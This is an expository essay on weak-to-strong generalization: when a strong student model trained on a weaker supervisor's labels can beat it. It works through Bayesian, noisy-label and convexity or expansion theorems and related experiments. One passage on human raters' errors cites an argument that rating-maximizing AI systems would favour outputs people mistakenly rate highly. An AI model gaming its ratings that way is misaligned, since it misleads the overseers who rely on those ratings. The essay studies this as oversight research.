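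A student's prior can make its answers better than its supervisor's. Suppose a supervisor gives good answers 90% of the time and bad ones otherwise, and the student has only two hypotheses, "always good" and "always bad", each with a 1% error rate. Out of 100 labels, 90 match "always good" and 10 match "always bad". Each label shifts the odds by a factor of 99 towards the hypothesis it matches, so "always good" ends up ahead by $80 \times \log_2 99$, or about 530 bits. The student then gives good answers 99% of the time, because it cannot represent a 90–10 split.

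The student does better here because its list of hypotheses leaves out the one that best fits the data. This is odd, since Bayesian methods usually work best when some hypothesis describes the data well. But it agrees with Lang and colleagues' condition that the student can't fit the supervisor's mistakes without making others.

A student that cannot predict particular mistakes might still learn how frequent they are. If it learned the hypothesis "good 90% of the time" and sampled its answers from it, it would make as many mistakes as its supervisor, but it would avoid them if it always gave the most probable answer. So the gain can depend on both what the student has learned and how people use it. Researchers normally score the more probable answer on yes-or-no tasks, while chatbots often sample their replies.

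As the student grows, it goes back to imitating the supervisor, because a sufficiently rich student will have the mixture as one of its hypotheses and, with enough labels, will favor it over the others. This could happen sooner if the student's pretraining data contained a lot of text written by the supervisor, since that would raise the prior on imitation.

### Limiting what the labels can do

An informal proposal for preventing this is to treat weak labels as *virtual evidence*, which only raises the odds of a claim by a chosen factor, whereas an ordinary Bayesian update on a label treats it as an established fact. For example, doubling odds of 2 to 1 makes them 4 to 1, which raises the probability from two thirds to four fifths.

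Softening each update by a fixed amount only delays the copying. If every label doubles the odds of the concepts that agree with it, the true concept loses one bit of its advantage on each of the supervisor's errors, or 0.2 bits per label on average. Its 1,000-bit advantage then lasts 5,000 labels instead of 1,385. The proposal therefore also limits the total influence of the weak labels, so that each label counts for less as the number of labels grows.

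Statisticians use a related technique when they doubt their models. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, point out that even a slight mismatch between a model and the data can greatly change a Bayesian conclusion. They update on the data being *close* to what was observed, instead of exactly equal to it. In practice this often means raising the probability of the data to a power between 0 and 1, which scales down its code length in bits.

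Such a power can limit the labels' total influence. If a student with $n$ labels uses the power $1000/(1000+n)$, the labels together carry the weight of $1000n/(1000+n)$ ordinary ones, which is always below 1,000. In the running example, the truth never loses more than 722 bits of its 1,000-bit lead, so it stays ahead of the imitation hypothesis for any number of labels.

A ceiling of 1,000 works only because of the numbers in the example. With a ceiling below 100, the truth would not have overtaken the unrelated concept, and the imitation hypothesis would have won if the ceiling were above 1,385. Choosing the ceiling requires knowing roughly how large the truth's advantage is, which can't be learned from the labels.

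The proposal is also only a sketch. It doesn't define how to measure a label's influence on a neural network, although the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, plays a similar role. Some patterns in the weak labels will be wrong, and the student will still learn them through soft updates. Limiting the labels' influence gives no new reason to expect good answers beyond human ability or on unfamiliar kinds of input.

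### A student with a fixed list of concepts

Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, rule out the imitation hypothesis by assumption and work out what follows. In their model, a pretrained language model contains $K$ concepts, such as personas. A question is a list of numbers $x$, and the answer under concept $k$ is $\beta_k^\top x$, a weighted sum of those numbers, plus random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The pretrained model uses concept $k$ with probability $\alpha_k$. The trainer wants it to always use a single concept, $k^*$.

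The supervisor already uses the right concept but carries it out badly, in one of two ways.

- A *noisy* supervisor has the correct weights $\beta_{k^*}$, and its answers contain extra random noise of variance $\sigma'^2$.
- A *biased* supervisor has the wrong weights, $\beta^w$, so its errors are systematic.

The concepts' weight vectors have length one and are orthogonal to each other. The biased supervisor's weight vector is orthogonal to all of them except the correct concept's. Its inner product with that vector, $b = \beta_{k^*}^\top \beta^w$, measures how good the supervisor is.

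Somerstep and colleagues first consider fine-tuning on the weak labels. Their student minimizes its squared distance from the labels plus $\eta$ times its squared distance from the pretrained model's average concept. The penalty stands in for the fact that fine-tuning usually changes only some of a model's weights, and only for a limited time. For a biased supervisor, they prove that the student's expected squared error is at least (up to constant factors)

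$$\left(\frac{1}{1+\eta}\right)^{2}\epsilon_w^2 + \left(\frac{\eta}{1+\eta}\right)^{2}\epsilon_s^2 + \frac{\eta}{(1+\eta)^2}\,(1-\alpha_{k^*})(1-b),$$

where $\epsilon_w^2$ is the supervisor's squared bias and $\epsilon_s^2$ is that of the pretrained model. With $\eta = 0$ the student inherits the supervisor's whole bias, and with a very large $\eta$ it keeps the pretrained model's. No value in between brings the error to zero, because both models are biased and averaging them doesn't cancel the biases.

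For example, suppose there are five equally probable concepts, the supervisor's vector has length one, and its overlap with the right concept is 0.6. The squared distance from the correct weights is then 0.8 for both the supervisor and the pretrained model. Fine-tuning does best at $\eta = 1$, where the student lies halfway between them and its squared distance is 0.56. The student beats its supervisor, but this bound prevents it from becoming perfect, however many labels it is trained on.

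Somerstep and colleagues call the problem "intractable without some structure on the relationship between the source and the target", where the source is the pretrained model. They assume that the true answers lie in the *convex hull* of the pretrained concepts' answers, meaning that some weighted average of those answers equals the truth. If so, the model already has the ability and the labels only have to select it.

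Under this assumption, a trainer who could see each concept's answers could correct the weak labels by replacing them with the nearest set of answers in the convex hull. Only the part of the supervisor's error that points along the hull could remain. A thousand labels can be wrong in a thousand independent directions, but a hull of five concepts extends in at most four, so if the errors are random, the correction leaves about 0.4% of the squared error. In the numerical case above, where the error is systematic, the squared distance falls from 0.8 to 0.128.

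### Letting the student answer again

Nobody can directly observe the concepts in a real language model, so Somerstep and colleagues use *in-context learning*, a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt. They show the pretrained model several questions with the supervisor's answers, followed by a new question, and record its reply as a refined label. They then fine-tune the model on the refined labels instead of the supervisor's.

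They assume that the model weighs its concepts by Bayes' rule when it reads the examples, with $\alpha_k$ as the prior. The model treats the examples as if they came from one of its own concepts, since it has no information about the supervisor's flaws. With $n$ examples, $m$ refined labels and $d$ numbers per question, the final student's expected error is at most a constant times

$$\frac{d\,\sigma^2}{m} + \sum_{k \neq k^*} \frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_{k^*}}\, e^{-n\rho}, \qquad \rho = \begin{cases} b^2/36\sigma^2 & \text{for a biased supervisor,} \\ 1/16(\sigma^2+\sigma'^2) & \text{for a noisy one.} \end{cases}$$

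The left-hand term is the usual error from learning from a limited number of refined labels. The sum reflects the chance that the model selects the wrong concept and shrinks exponentially as the number of examples grows. In the numerical case with $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, the sum is 0.027 after 50 examples and 0.0002 after 100. Halving the supervisor's overlap with the right concept quadruples the number of examples needed, so a poor supervisor slows the student's learning but does not limit its final accuracy.

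In this model, unlike in the earlier calculation, more weak labels always help, because none of the $K$ concepts reproduces the supervisor's mistakes. The guarantee also depends on $\alpha_{k^*}$, the prior on the right concept. If $\alpha_{k^*}$ is a thousand times smaller, the student in the numerical case needs about 69 more examples, and if it is zero, no number of examples is enough.

The main experiment taught a model to talk like a pirate, which separates the style the labels teach from the facts the student already has. Small models such as Falcon-7B and Llama-2-7B were instructed to answer general questions like pirates. Asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, Falcon answered in pirate style that it was John Wayne. GPT-3.5, given examples of such answers and the same question, kept the style and correctly named Paul Newman. But when the team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 directly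 on Falcon's answers and asked it for words that rhyme with "instruct", it produced a pirate greeting and no rhymes.

The team compared refinement with two methods adapted from Burns and colleagues. In bootstrapping, the supervisor trains GPT-3.5, which then trains GPT-4o-mini. In the mixed-answer method, GPT-4o-mini trains on each question twice, once with the supervisor's answer and once with its own. GPT-4o graded the trained models' replies from 1 to 10 for content and for style. These are the scores on 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

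| Method | Supervisor | Content | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement | Llama-2-7B | 7.33 | 7.99 |
| Refinement | Falcon-7B | 7.58 | 5.70 |
| Bootstrapping | Llama-2-7B | 3.79 | 8.42 |
| Bootstrapping | Falcon-7B | 2.88 | 4.49 |
| Mixed answers | Llama-2-7B | 7.92 | 2.38 |
| Mixed answers | Falcon-7B | 6.14 | 3.57 |

With Llama-2 as supervisor, bootstrapping passed on both the style and the errors. Mixed answers protected the content but lost most of the style, while refinement kept most of the style and content. These results fit the theory, in which mixing in the student's own answers acts like a larger $\eta$. But each prompt contained only five examples, so the experiment doesn't test how the error falls as the number of examples grows.

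On mathematical word problems, GPT-3.5 often became substantially worse after fine-tuning on weak answers and better after fine-tuning on refined ones. GPT-4o-mini gained little even from refined answers. In these experiments, Somerstep and colleagues compare the student with the same model before weak supervision, and argue that weak-to-strong generalization has occurred only if the student beats that baseline. This is a stricter test than beating the supervisor, because a strong model can lose some of its ability and still be better than a weak one.

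*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that when the supervisor's answers lie far from those of the right concept, refined labels can keep an error that more data won't remove. In its experiments, refinement did better than training on weak labels but worse than training on a stand-in for perfect labels.

The theory also assumes that the supervisor's errors don't resemble any of the student's other concepts, but Somerstep and colleagues found a case where they did. To get a model to write about women more often in male-dominated jobs, they trained it on biographies of famous women that contained planted factual errors. When they asked the model to infer the values behind these biographies, the false accounts of women's achievements led it to pick up toxic values instead. They therefore dropped the inference step and asked the model only to improve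 each biography. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy score was 8.76 out of ten before training, 6.81 after training on the flawed biographies and 8.77 after training on the improved ones.

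## Is averaging out random errors an exception?

When a supervisor's mistakes are random, a student can become far more accurate than its labels. Burns and colleagues saw this when they flipped labels at random, and anyone who averages several rough measurements relies on the same effect. The labels don't produce this gain by themselves, because a student can only average labels that it treats as bearing on the same question, and the labels don't determine which ones those are.

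### Twenty-five labels for one answer

Suppose 1,000 yes-or-no items are split into 40 groups of 25, and all the items in a group have the same true answer. For example, each group might be 25 photographs of one bird, and the question might be whether its species migrates. The supervisor labels every item, and each label is independently correct with probability 0.7.

Take a student that must give the same answer to every item in a group. It goes with the majority of the 25 labels, so it is wrong about a group only if at least 13 labels are wrong. The probability of this is

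$$\sum_{k=13}^{25} \binom{25}{k}\, 0.3^{k}\, 0.7^{25-k} \approx 0.017.$$

The student is therefore right about 98% of the time, 28 percentage points more than its supervisor. A student that can answer each item separately, and doesn't expect the items to resemble each other, has the uniform prior again. The best it can do is copy each label, so it is right 70% of the time, like its supervisor.

Now suppose the supervisor labels 28 of the groups perfectly and gets every item wrong in the other 12. Its accuracy is still 70%. The student that takes majorities repeats all of its mistakes, so it also scores 70% and gains nothing. The student can't detect this from the labels, because all 25 labels in every group agree, as they would if the supervisor were perfect.

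A different arrangement of the same number of errors makes the student worse than its supervisor. Thirteen wrong labels are enough to change the majority in a group, so 299 errors can change it in 23 groups. The student then answers 17 of the 40 groups correctly and scores 42.5%, while the supervisor is still right on 70% of the items.

The student also loses if its groups are wrong. Suppose the errors are random again, but each group contains 13 items whose correct answer is yes and 12 whose correct answer is no. A single answer for the whole group is right on at most 13 of the 25 items, or 52%.

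So the gain depended on two assumptions. The first, that answers are shared within groups, is an inductive bias about the target concept. The second, that errors are independent, is part of the student's error model, and the student relies on it whenever it adopts a group's majority answer.

We can also measure how much information the labels contributed. There are $2^{1000}$ ways to answer 1,000 yes-or-no items, but only $2^{40}$ of them give the same answer throughout each group. A student that considers only these needs 40 bits to find the right one. A label that is right 70% of the time carries about 0.12 bits, so 1,000 labels carry at most about 119 bits. That is enough for this student, but far less than the 1,000 bits it would need if it considered every possible set of answers.

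This is a problem for the strong version of the claim, in which the whole gain comes from a bias that favoured the target concept. The student's bias ruled out nearly all the wrong functions, but it didn't favour the true function over any of the other $2^{40} - 1$ that remained, and the student relied on the labels to choose among them. The modest version still holds, because a guarantee needs an assumption about which items share an answer.

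### How many noisy labels are enough?

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, proved a general theorem about averaging of this kind. Their learner has a list of $N$ rules, one of which is true. Each training input is drawn at random, and the supervisor mislabels it with probability $\eta$, independently each time, which is called random classification noise. The learner outputs the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels.

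To see why this works, take a rule that differs from the truth on a share $d$ of inputs. It disagrees with a label in two cases: when the rule is wrong and the label right, and when the rule is right and the label wrong. Its expected rate of disagreement is

$$d(1-\eta) + (1-d)\eta = \eta + d(1-2\eta).$$

The true rule has $d = 0$, so it disagrees with a share $\eta$ of the labels. If $\eta$ is below one half, every rule that differs from the truth disagrees more often, and with enough labels the learner can detect the difference. To have a probability of at least $1-\delta$ of finding a rule with error below $\varepsilon$, it is enough to have

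$$m \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2 (1-2\eta)^2} \ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

labels. If the learner knows only an upper limit on the noise rate, that limit takes the place of $\eta$. Here is the bound for a million rules, an error of at most 10% and a 95% chance of success.

| Noise rate $\eta$ | Sufficient number of labels |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3,500 |
| 10% | 5,500 |
| 30% | 22,000 |
| 45% | 350,000 |
| 49% | 8.8 million |

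The number of rules matters much less than the noise rate, because it enters through a logarithm. With a trillion rules instead of a million, the figure for 30% noise rises from 22,000 to about 39,000.

But the logarithm doesn't help a learner that considers every possible function. With $n$ inputs and yes-or-no labels there are $2^n$ functions, and at 30% noise the bound is more than 800 labels per input. The theorem can guarantee success even here because the supervisor makes a fresh random error each time an input comes up, so the learner can average repeated labels for one input without assuming that different inputs are related. Students in weak-to-strong experiments usually can't do this because they see a single fixed label for each question.

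For infinite classes, the VC dimension replaces the logarithm of $N$. The VC dimension is the limit mentioned earlier, the largest number of inputs that the functions in a class can label in every possible way. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* shows that for a class with VC dimension $v$ and a noise rate of $\tfrac12 - \Delta$, on the order of $v/(\varepsilon\Delta^2)$ labels are enough, up to logarithmic factors. In the example with 40 groups, $v$ is 40 for the student that answers alike within groups and 1,000 for the student that answers freely. By this bound, the free student needs 25 times as many labels, or 25 per item instead of 25 per group.

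Angluin and Laird also show how a learner can estimate the noise rate without seeing any true answers. The true rule disagrees with a share $\eta$ of the labels and every other rule disagrees at least as often, so the lowest disagreement rate on the list estimates $\eta$. The estimate assumes that the truth is on the list and that errors are independent, so it is consistent with the earlier argument that weak labels can't reveal the supervisor's accuracy. When the supervisor gets 12 whole groups wrong, the lowest disagreement rate is zero, and the learner would conclude that its supervisor never errs.

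### Why must the noise rate be below one half?

At a noise rate of one half, a label carries no information about the truth. Above one half, the opposite of the truth fits the labels better than the truth does. If the supervisor in the group example were right 30% of the time, the majority would be right for about 2% of the groups. A learner told that the noise rate was above one half could reverse every label, but it couldn't work this out from the labels alone.

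With more than two possible answers, random errors can average out even if the supervisor is wrong most of the time. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) considers $K$ classes, with errors spread evenly over the wrong ones. It proves that certain neural networks approach the best possible accuracy, given unlimited data, if the noise rate is below $(K-1)/K$. With ten classes, just under 90% of the labels can be wrong. The correct class is still the most frequent label for each input, because each of the nine wrong ones gets less than a tenth of the labels. The proof again relies on an assumption about the learner, namely that the network is *consistent*, which roughly means that its estimates converge to the true probabilities as the data grow.

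### When errors depend on the input

Independent errors can be more common on some inputs than on others. The truth still has the lowest expected rate of disagreement with the supervisor if the supervisor is right more than half the time on *every* input, but being right that often on average isn't enough.

Angluin and Laird give an example with two inputs, $a$ and $b$, whose true answers are both yes. Input $a$ comes up 10% of the time, and the supervisor mislabels it 60% of the time. Input $b$ comes up 90% of the time, and the supervisor mislabels it 48% of the time. The true rule disagrees with

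$$0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.48 = 49.2\%$$

of the labels. The rule that answers no to $a$ and yes to $b$ disagrees with only 47.2%. Fewer than half the labels are wrong overall, but a learner that minimizes disagreements will settle on the false rule, and more labels only make this more certain.

Errors chosen by an adversary are harder still to overcome. In a model that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1985, an adversary controls each training example with probability $\eta$ and can choose both the input and its label. Angluin and Laird cite a result by Kearns and Li that, for a wide range of hypothesis classes, no learner can guarantee an error below $\varepsilon$ if $\eta$ is $\varepsilon$ or more. An adversary who controls 1% of the examples therefore rules out any guarantee of an error below 1%, whereas a learner facing independent errors at a rate of 30% can reach any level of accuracy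 if it has enough labels.

### Asking again and asking others

Asking a supervisor the same question repeatedly does not average out random errors in its labels if the supervisor is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same answer to the same question. A fixed model that reports its more probable answer is deterministic, so asking it 25 times produces 25 copies of one label.

Repetition can help if the supervisor's answers vary, but it only recovers the supervisor's most frequent answer to each question. Suppose a supervisor is right 90% of the time on three quarters of the questions and 10% of the time on the rest. Its overall accuracy is $0.675 + 0.025 = 70\%$. After many repetitions, the majority answer is right on the three quarters and wrong on the rest, so accuracy rises to 75% but no higher.

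Several supervisors help only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three supervisors each have 70% accuracy, and the student trusts the majority.

- If they err independently, the majority is right 78.4% of the time.
- If they err on the same questions, it is right 70% of the time, and two of the supervisors are redundant.
- If no two of them ever err on the same question, it is always right.
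- If exactly two err whenever any of them does, it is wrong on 45% of the questions, so it is right only 55% of the time.

Shared errors also limit what a large panel can achieve. Suppose $n$ supervisors give numerical ratings whose errors have mean zero, equal variance, and a correlation of $\rho$ between any two supervisors. The average rating is then as precise as the average of $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent ratings. With a correlation of 0.2, 25 supervisors are equivalent to about 4.3 independent ones, and no panel, however large, is equivalent to more than 5. If the supervisors also share a bias, averaging does not reduce it.

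### Do neural networks average out errors?

Neural networks can remove a large amount of random error. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each correctly labelled image, they added up to 100 images with labels picked at random from the ten digits. With 100 added, about 11 of every 101 labels were correct, compared with 10.1 if every label had been random. A convolutional network, which looks for the same local patterns all over an image, still reached 91% accuracy on correctly labelled test images.

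The network's design mattered a great deal. A perceptron, which has no hidden layers and only adds up weighted pixels, reached about 40% at the same noise level. Deeper networks were also more robust on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Since the training labels were equally noisy for every network, the differences must come from the networks themselves.

In most of these experiments, each image appeared many times, once with its correct label and otherwise with random ones. This resembles repeatedly asking the same question of a supervisor whose answers vary, so the networks might have been averaging the labels for each image. To check, Rolnick and colleagues put the random labels on new images instead, and the results were essentially the same. The networks must therefore have averaged labels across different images, which required treating those images as alike.

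Another of their experiments fits this explanation. Randomly labeled images from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with other classes, lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 only about half as much as randomly labeled CIFAR-10 images did. Randomly labeled images of pure static did not noticeably lower it. A wrong label seems to do harm to the extent that the network groups its image with the test images.

The number of labels needed also grows roughly as the theory predicts. To reach 90% on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty. Including the random labels, the total rises from 22,000 to 510,000, a factor of 23. The correct label's advantage over chance shrinks by a factor of 4.6, so the theory predicts an increase of 4.6 squared, or about 21.

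Rolnick and colleagues then biased the errors towards particular wrong digits. Using 20 noisy labels for each correct one, they made one wrong label for each digit gradually more common until it appeared as often as the correct label. Accuracy hardly changed until the two were almost equally common. They conclude that networks tolerate patterned errors if the correct label is slightly more common than any wrong one.

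The random-flip experiment described earlier, from the appendix of Burns and colleagues, is a more direct example of weak supervision. The student's gain there depended on more than averaging, because the student was a linear classifier on features from a pretrained model. It could average labels across science questions because those features already placed related questions near each other, and a linear rule has limited freedom to fit random flips.

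In another version of that experiment, the team added random flips to the labels of a supervisor whose errors the student could reproduce. The student recovered roughly the supervisor's original accuracy, having removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

The team also made several sets of labels with equal accuracy but different patterns of error. In each set they flipped the labels of a different group of questions: random ones, the longest, the shortest, those on which a model trained on true labels was least confident, or those it got right with the most confidence. The PGR varied widely between the sets. When the errors fell on the longest questions, students overfitted to them much faster than to a weak model's errors. With random flips, students often kept improving throughout training.

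Burns and colleagues tried adding random noise to a supervisor's labels to hide its systematic errors. The students copied the weak labels less closely, especially early in training, but their final accuracy didn't improve. We would expect this from the arithmetic above. Flipping a random share of the labels weakens every pattern in them, but if the share is below one half, a type of question that had mostly wrong labels before still does.

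Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested the two kinds of error on transformers, the type of network behind language models. The models trained from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so only regularities across problems could lead a model to favor one over the other. Krestnikov divided the probability a model gave to the correct solution by the total probability it gave to that solution and every wrong one the error generator could have produced. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%.

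With random errors, a model with 86 million parameters assigned 59% of the probability to the correct solution, a modest preference that smaller models did not show on the same problems. With one false rule applied consistently, there was no preference for the truth. The correct solution's share was 48.8%, and Krestnikov attributes the small shortfall from 50% to the false solutions being shorter.

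In models with 418 million to 3 billion parameters, the share was about 55% to 57% with random errors. It fell to about 43% to 45% when a single digit in the problem determined which of several errors appeared, a pattern the models could learn. This drop doesn't prove that the models adopted the false pattern. They may just have become less confident in the correct solution, which was still more probable than the specific error in the training data. The result for consistent rules also had an exception. When the rule changed only the first multiplication in a solution, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 55.6%. Nobody yet knows which properties of a false rule determine the result.

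Frequency mattered a great deal with consistent rules. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the models preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons. At 80%, they preferred it in 90%.

### Will a student copy people's errors?

Researchers disagree about whether human errors are the kind that a student can average out. In *AGI ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, Yudkowsky (2022) argues that they aren't. The version published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes human raters' mistakes as "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". Yudkowsky concludes that the best way to predict human ratings is to model what people would say, including their mistakes. This is the imitation hypothesis. He is especially concerned about systems that maximize their ratings, since these would favour the cases that people mistakenly rate highly.

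Critics have answered by citing Rolnick and colleagues, who found that networks learned well even when the errors favoured particular wrong digits. Such errors can be described very briefly, for example as "often labels a 1 as a 7". The critics also point out that larger students in the experiments of Burns and colleagues copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes.

In the digit experiments, however, no wrong label was ever more common than the correct one. Suppose 20% of the 1s are labeled 7 and the rest are labeled 1. A network that learns these labels perfectly will give a new 1 a 20% probability of being a 7 and an 80% probability of being a 1. Researchers score only its most probable answer, so it counts as correct even though it has learned the error. If 60% of the 1s were labeled 7, the same network would answer 7.

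That explanation is incomplete. It predicts that accuracy should stay flat until a wrong label becomes as common as the correct one, but accuracy fell gradually as evenly spread noise increased. Limited data probably explains the decline, because networks at different noise levels reached similar accuracy once they had enough labels.

Still, the rejoinder is right that the digit experiments don't test the case Yudkowsky describes, where people give the wrong answer to some type of question more often than the right one. The experiments that include such cases mostly support him. Students gained little from a supervisor whose errors they could reproduce, and Krestnikov's models followed a consistent false rule when it was more common than the truth.

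The evidence from larger students is harder to interpret because a student can share its supervisor's mistakes without copying them. On a rough reading of the charts in Burns and colleagues, a typical student of a 60%-accurate supervisor might agree with 90% of the supervisor's right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. The student would then be wrong on 34% of all questions, including the 28% on which it shares the supervisor's mistake. But some questions are hard for both models, and a student trained on true labels would miss some of the same ones. Only the mistakes that true labels would have prevented count as copied, so copying may not be the main obstacle even though most of the student's mistakes are shared. Larger students may share fewer errors partly because they find fewer questions hard.

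Burns and colleagues call random noise "very disanalogous" to human errors. They also expect future models to be very good at predicting what people will say, whereas their students had no comparable training in predicting small models' answers. Larger students' resistance to a small model's mistakes is therefore weak evidence that they would resist a person's. A better test would use questions that most people get wrong in a recognizable way, and compare a student trained on people's answers with the same student trained on the correct answers.

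## What do the proofs of improvement assume about the student?

Several theorems guarantee that a student will beat its supervisor, some even when every mistake is systematic. By the two-world argument, reversing the true answer wherever the student and supervisor disagree turns a gain into a loss. Each guarantee for a fixed set of labels must therefore include an assumption that fails after the reversal. We can find that assumption by changing only the true answers and checking which condition no longer holds.

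### A student that can only answer on a line

In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) study tasks with numerical answers, scored by squared error. The student keeps its pretrained representation, the list of numbers it uses internally to describe an input, and typically learns only a linear function of that representation. Training picks the function closest to the supervisor's from those the student can learn.

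If there are only two questions, we can draw any function as a point whose coordinates are its two answers. Suppose the student can learn only points on the horizontal axis, so its second answer is always 0. If the supervisor's answers are (2, 1), the student learns (2, 0), the closest point on the axis.

If the truth is (1, 0), the supervisor's squared error is 2 and the student's is 1. If the truth is (2, 2), the supervisor's squared error is 1 and the student's is 4. The labels and the student are the same in both cases, but the truth lies on the axis only in the first.

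The general theorem assumes that the student's hypothesis class is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members, and that it contains the truth. If $R(A,B)$ is the mean squared difference between the predictions of $A$ and $B$, then

$$R(\text{student}, \text{truth}) \le R(\text{supervisor}, \text{truth}) - R(\text{student}, \text{supervisor}).$$

Charikar and colleagues call the last term the *misfit*. It measures how far the student remains from the weak labels after training, and the student improves by at least this much.

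The proof uses the angle at the student between the lines to the supervisor and the truth. If this angle were less than 90 degrees, the student could get closer to the supervisor by moving slightly towards the truth. The points along the way belong to the class because it is convex, so the student would not have been the closest point in the class to the supervisor. The angle is therefore at least 90 degrees, and the inequality follows from Pythagoras' theorem.

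If the student's class is not convex, the student can have a larger error than its supervisor. Suppose the class contains only (0, 0) and (3, 0), and the supervisor's answers are (2, 0). The student learns (3, 0), the closer of the two. If the truth is (0, 0), the student's squared error is 9 and the supervisor's is 4.

Researchers can measure the misfit without true answers, and in experiments by Charikar and colleagues it closely matched the actual gain. But it measures the gain only if the truth is in the class or close to it. In the two-question example, the misfit is 1 for both versions of the truth, but in the second the student's error rises by 3. The class must also exclude the supervisor's answers, because a student that could output any point would learn those answers, (2, 1), with no misfit and no gain. The argument does not require the student to be more capable than the supervisor.

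A second theorem allows the truth to lie slightly outside the class. If the lowest mean squared error in the class is $\varepsilon$, the guarantee weakens by a term of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ and by further terms that shrink as the number of weak labels grows. In the example, let the truth be $(1, h)$ with $h \ge 0$. The gain is $1 - 2h$, so the student beats its supervisor if $h < 1/2$ and does worse if $h > 1/2$.

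### When similar inputs must get the same answer

Lang and colleagues prove guarantees for classification. Their supervisor is a fixed function of the input, so none of its errors are random. It may leave some inputs unlabelled. The argument depends on which inputs are neighbours. A film review's neighbours, for example, could be its paraphrases. A student is *robust* at a review if it gives the same answer to the review and its neighbours.

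Suppose 1,000 reviews are truly favourable, and the supervisor labels 800 of them correctly and 200 incorrectly. The student marks 760 of the 800 as favourable. Because it is robust at all 1,000 reviews, it must also mark every paraphrase of those 760 as favourable, whatever the supervisor's label. If 152 of the 200 mislabelled reviews are such paraphrases, the student corrects at least 152 labels and mislabels 40 reviews that the supervisor labelled correctly. Its error rate is at most 8.8%, while the supervisor's is 20%.

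*Expansion* guarantees that there are enough of these paraphrases. Within one true class, let $G$ be the correctly labelled inputs and $B$ the mislabelled ones. For a set $U$ of inputs from $G$, let $N(U)$ be all their neighbours. The data satisfy $(c,q)$-expansion if

$$P(N(U) \mid B) > c\,P(U \mid G) \quad \text{whenever } P(U \mid G) > q.$$

Here $P(U \mid G)$ is the share of $G$ that belongs to $U$. In the example, $U$ is the 760 reviews, or 95% of $G$. An expansion of $c = 0.8$ means that at least 76% of the mislabelled reviews, or 152, are neighbours of reviews in $U$.

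The expansion condition only has to hold for sets $U$ that some student in the hypothesis class could answer both correctly and robustly. A richer class has more such sets, so its expansion can only be the same or lower. Expansion therefore depends on the student as well as the data.

### The error bound

Within one true class, let $\alpha$ be the supervisor's error rate, $D$ the share of inputs on which the student disagrees with the weak labels, and $E$ the student's true error rate. If the student is right on a share $b$ of the mislabelled inputs, then on yes-or-no questions

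$$E = D + \alpha(1 - 2b).$$

This restates the earlier formula for gains from disagreements, since the student corrects a share $\alpha b$ of all inputs and introduces errors on a share $D - \alpha b$. If $b = 0$, the student repeats all of the supervisor's errors and adds its own. Expansion sets a minimum for $b$.

Lang and colleagues require $D$ to be small enough that a robust student gets at least three quarters of the correctly labelled inputs right. It then gets at least a share $3c/4$ of the mislabelled ones right too. If $r$ is the share of inputs at which the student is not robust, their bound is

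$$E \le D + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right) + \frac{2\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\,r.$$

The middle term is the supervisor's error rate, reduced to account for expansion, and it is negative when $c$ exceeds two thirds. The last term accounts for inputs where the student's correct answers may not carry over to paraphrases. If the student is fully robust, the bound is below the supervisor's error rate when $D$ is less than $3c\alpha/2$. A tighter version of the theorem gives exactly 8.8% in the example.

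Earlier proofs of this kind required the student, for most inputs, to give the input and *all* its neighbours the same answer. Lang and colleagues also cover students that give the same answer to an input and most of its neighbours. For instance, if a student gives different answers to 2% of neighbouring pairs on average, then at most 20% of inputs get a different answer from more than a tenth of their neighbours. But their theorem requires a stronger form of expansion, which must still hold when we ignore a small share of the links between neighbours.

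### Inputs without labels

Similar reasoning covers inputs that the supervisor did not label. Suppose the student is wrong on a share $e$ of the unlabelled inputs in one true class. Its wrong answers carry over to neighbours with correct labels, and its right answers carry over to neighbours with wrong labels. Both contradict the supervisor. If the unlabelled inputs expand by a factor $c$ to both groups, then

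$$D \ge (1-\alpha)\,c\,e + \alpha\,c\,(1-e), \quad\text{so}\quad e \le \frac{D - c\alpha}{c(1-2\alpha)}.$$

The full theorem adds a term for inputs where the student is not robust, and it cannot guarantee an error below $q$. In the running example, $D = 0.192$, so if $q$ is at most 6.7%, the student is wrong on at most 6.7% of the unlabelled favourable reviews.

If the true answer to each of the 192 disputed reviews is reversed, the student's error rate rises from 8.8% to 20%, and the supervisor's falls from 20% to 8.8%. The student is exactly as robust as before, but expansion fails, because only 48 of the reviews that are still truly favourable are mislabelled, and none of those 48 is a paraphrase of a review that the student marks as favourable. The guarantee relied on paraphrases usually having the same true answer, which is an assumption about the target.

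### Testing the conditions on film reviews

Lang and colleagues tested their conditions on reviews from IMDb, a film website. The supervisor was a rule that labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", and negative if "horrible" appeared more often. It left the other 94% of reviews unlabelled. The student was a linear classifier on features from SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns text into a list of numbers.

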